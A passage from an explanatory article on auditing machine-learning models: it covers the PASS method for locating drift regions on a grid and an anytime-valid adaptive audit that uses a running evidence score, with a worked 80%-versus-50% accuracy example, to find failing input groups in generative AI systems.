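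PASS also needs a minimum size, because it checks unvisited areas on a grid. Pyeon and colleagues advise making the cells no wider than half the width of the smallest drift that matters. A square with 1% of a two-dimensional space covers 10% of each input's range, while a box with 1% of an eight-dimensional space covers 56% of each range, so a group of that size is much less specific when there are many inputs.

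PASS also creates new inputs close to earlier errors. This may be possible in an industrial experiment, but a bank can't create loan applicants, so it would have to label the most similar real ones. The labels are also poorly suited to estimating overall accuracy, because PASS deliberately collects them where the model does badly.

### Audits that can stop at any time

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* addresses settings where labels are even scarcer. Experts may have to grade each answer from a generative AI system, so developers often test it on only 10 to 50 cases and choose each new case after seeing the previous results. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid under these conditions.

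The auditor sets a required accuracy and a minimum prevalence, the smallest share of all inputs that a group must have. In each round, the auditor chooses a group that meets this minimum, draws a case from it at random, and grades the model's answer. A running score measures the evidence that some group falls below the required accuracy, much as e-detectors measure evidence of drift.

Suppose the required accuracy is 80% and the auditor suspects a group with 50%. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by the same kind of factors as in a CUSUM chart, 0.625 (0.5/0.8) for each right answer and 2.5 (0.5/0.2) for each wrong one. Once the score reaches 20, the auditor can conclude that a failing group exists, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Five wrong answers in eight cases give a score of about 24, which is enough. If the group's true accuracy is 50%, reaching 20 takes about 13 cases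 on average. The paper reports that some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

The auditor can switch groups after any answer without correcting for the number of groups, because there is only one score. But cases from a poorly chosen group tend to reduce the evidence gathered so far. In a group with 90% accuracy, for example, the average factor is about 0.81.

A second score tests the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget. Evidence against this claim means the system has passed this audit. It rules out a large failing group only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists, so a weak auditor can't certify a system by failing to find a problem.

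These audits compare performance with a fixed standard, so they can find a failing group but can't show that it has got worse. The minimum prevalence prevents an auditor from defining a group as the few inputs already known to fail. Random sampling prevents the auditor from picking only the hardest cases in a group, which would make its accuracy look lower than it is. If a group makes up 1% of the inputs, the auditor would have to look through about 100 unlabelled inputs to find each case, but would need to grade only that case.
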